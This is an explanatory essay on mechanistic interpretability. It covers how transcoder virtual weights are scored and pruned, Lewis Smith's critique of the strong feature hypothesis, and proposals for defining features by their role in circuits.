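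They measured each weight in two ways. Its "helpfulness" is the average rise in loss when they delete it. For a weight $w$ that leads to an output token, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + sw\,c\right],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token, and $c$ is 1 if the token is correct and 0 otherwise. For "utions" after "IN", $c$ is always 0 and the logarithm is always negative, so deleting the weight always lowers the loss.

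A harmful weight may still have almost no effect. "Effectiveness" estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For the same kind of weight, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p\,(1 - p)\right].$$

If $s$ is 1, a weight of 3 that promotes a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 that promotes a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, both sensible continuations.

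Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights usefully promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, the largest weights promoted Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones except at the very top of the range, where all the sampled weights were helpful.

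The largest weights can also hide how a feature works, because other weights can cancel them out. One feature was active on line breaks in repeated declarations in code, yet its largest positive inputs came from the token's position in the text. A second set of position inputs arrived through attention and almost exactly offset them. Together, the two sets supplied at most about 30 per cent of what the feature needed to become active. The feature depended on attention to earlier code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens kept it from responding to them.

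The researchers then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing 99 per cent of the weights would leave about as many as the original model has parameters, but performance suffers badly. A better way of scoring the weights would probably not help much, because 47.6 per cent of a random sample were helpful on average. If the benefits of separate weights simply add up, 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. The total effect of the harmful weights in the sample was about a thirteenth of that of the helpful ones.

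Turner and colleagues attribute the large number of useful weights to the choice of units. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one. A rule that endings lead to beginnings takes a million weights if the units are tokens, but only one if they are the two categories. With better units, they argue, researchers could discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful. This is plausible, but text also contains a huge number of small regularities about which token follows which, and no choice of units would remove them. Some of the transcoder's features also had several meanings, and the model was still improving when training stopped, so the results could differ for larger or better-trained models.

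Researchers could test the explanation by rewriting one small model in terms of neurons, transcoder features and pieces of the weights, then counting how many connections each version needs to stay within the same loss. The count should include the information needed to describe the units, because a version could otherwise need fewer connections only by using very complicated units. If one kind of unit needed far fewer connections, this would be strong evidence for using that kind. If all of them needed tens of millions, better units alone would not make the whole model readable. For large models, Olah and colleagues suggest measuring the exact effects of a small sample of weights and using them to check the scores that take less compute.

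### The strong feature hypothesis

If the right features are the ones that make connections sparse, researchers cannot finish a list of features before they study circuits. In *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who was then working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, had already made a more general case for studying what features do. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but doubted that everything a network does consists of operations on such directions. He doubted even more that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. The two claims he doubted form the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely, so researchers could look for danger by checking the catalogue. Smith was not sure how many people would defend this view outright, but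 he thought that common methods assumed it.

One of his objections concerns features that have a role in the computation but no counterpart in the text. A program might use a variable to count how many times it has repeated a step. If a network did the same, the texts that activate this variable might have nothing obvious in common. A researcher would probably call the feature uninterpretable, because it makes sense only to someone who knows the procedure it belongs to.

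Another objection comes from his own work on small Pythia models. Several SAE features seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested narrower meanings. A label based on those texts would therefore have been a poor guide to what the features did in this circuit. Anthropic's two features for green show that the problem also occurs in a large model.

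Smith also argued that naming a feature postpones the explanation. If a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature, someone still has to explain how that feature detects Arabic. It might respond to the alphabet alone or also to grammar, which would be very different mechanisms. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that this objection was probably always fatal to the version in which every feature has a single meaning, and that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". The objection shows that a catalogue of features is not a full explanation. It is weaker against circuit researchers, who explain each feature by earlier ones until they reach the input tokens, at least where error nodes don't block the trace.

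Smith's most far-reaching argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't represent in any particular place. The chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may prefer a move because a long search found that the move had a better expected result, although no single variable contains the reason. Similarly, a model might pursue a goal through the combined effect of many separate habits, and a catalogue of its features would then have no entry for the goal. Smith concluded that features are useful for finding examples of worrying representations, but that a list of features cannot show that a model has no such representations.

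AlphaZero is weak evidence about language models because its search runs outside the network. Smith himself would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. In the discussion of his essay, he said that a mechanism with a clear function would count against the hypothesis if nobody could usefully describe it in terms of directions. His example was the circular features that Engels and colleagues found, but Gupta and colleagues' later work on weekdays weakens that example.

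One commenter wondered whether someone could build a toy model that represents something only in this indirect way. Researchers could train small networks to play a game and look for a rule that a network always follows, where removing any one direction makes the network break the rule only in certain positions. Finding one would show that a trained network can know a rule indirectly. Finding a single direction behind every rule they tested would support the stronger hypothesis for such networks, but it would be weak evidence about goals in a language model.

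### Defining features by what uses them

The obvious alternative is to define a feature by what it does in the network. Researchers who favor neurons as the unit of analysis already use a similar standard. Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activations by circuit, and Shone and Dunlap examine what the neuron adds to the output. Bushnaq's example of animals and their attributes suggests defining directions by their role in the network too.

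Defining features by use is circular. If a feature is whatever a circuit reads, and a circuit is a set of connected features, neither definition gives researchers a place to start. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) addresses this problem. The essay began from the idea that gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network, acts on circuits as natural selection acts on organisms. CarolusRenniusVitellius came to think that the main difficulty was deciding where one circuit ends and another begins, because the theory's predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit.

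The essay proposes looking for things that training selects together, but the proposal is incomplete. Induction suggests why this might work. An induction head needs the information that a previous token head writes to the residual stream, so training should tend to preserve both. But other mechanisms might use the same previous token head, which would then belong to several circuits. Such a method could be tested on snapshots from the training of a small model with known circuits. If it grouped the right parts without a list of features, circuits could provide an independent starting point. If small changes in the training data altered its groups, the groups would be as arbitrary as the size of an SAE dictionary.

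### Whether a working definition is enough

Some researchers reply that no single definition is necessary, because "feature" can mean different things for different purposes. In Smith's own example, a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately has six features, but a large dictionary might contain nine, one for each combination. The nine entries are useful for testing if the network treats all examples of a combination, such as blue squares, alike. A researcher can then test one or two examples of each combination, much as programmers test one input from each class that a program should handle in the same way.

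The longer list can still lead to wrong predictions. Removing the network's direction for blue should change its responses to blue circles, squares and triangles together, but a list of nine unrelated features gives no reason to expect this. This should matter to anyone who wants to predict the effects of an edit, though it may not matter to people who use the cases to organise tests.

How much precision researchers need therefore depends on their goal. Smith, who later co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes SAEs in his review as useful for exploration and approximation, but not as a search for a model's true variables. A working definition is enough for those uses. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work, and points to progress towards simpler circuits that meet strict tests of faithfulness. This goal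 requires explanations that use the same variables as the network, or at least make the same predictions as explanations that do.

Researchers could extend the coloured shapes example to find out how often the difference matters. They could take concepts that a language model might represent either in parts or as whole combinations, write down what each account predicts for an edit to one part, and then make the edit. They would need to choose the concepts at random, since it is easy to find a few that favour one account. If lists of combinations predicted the results as well as separate parts did, it would matter little in practice which features are the real ones.
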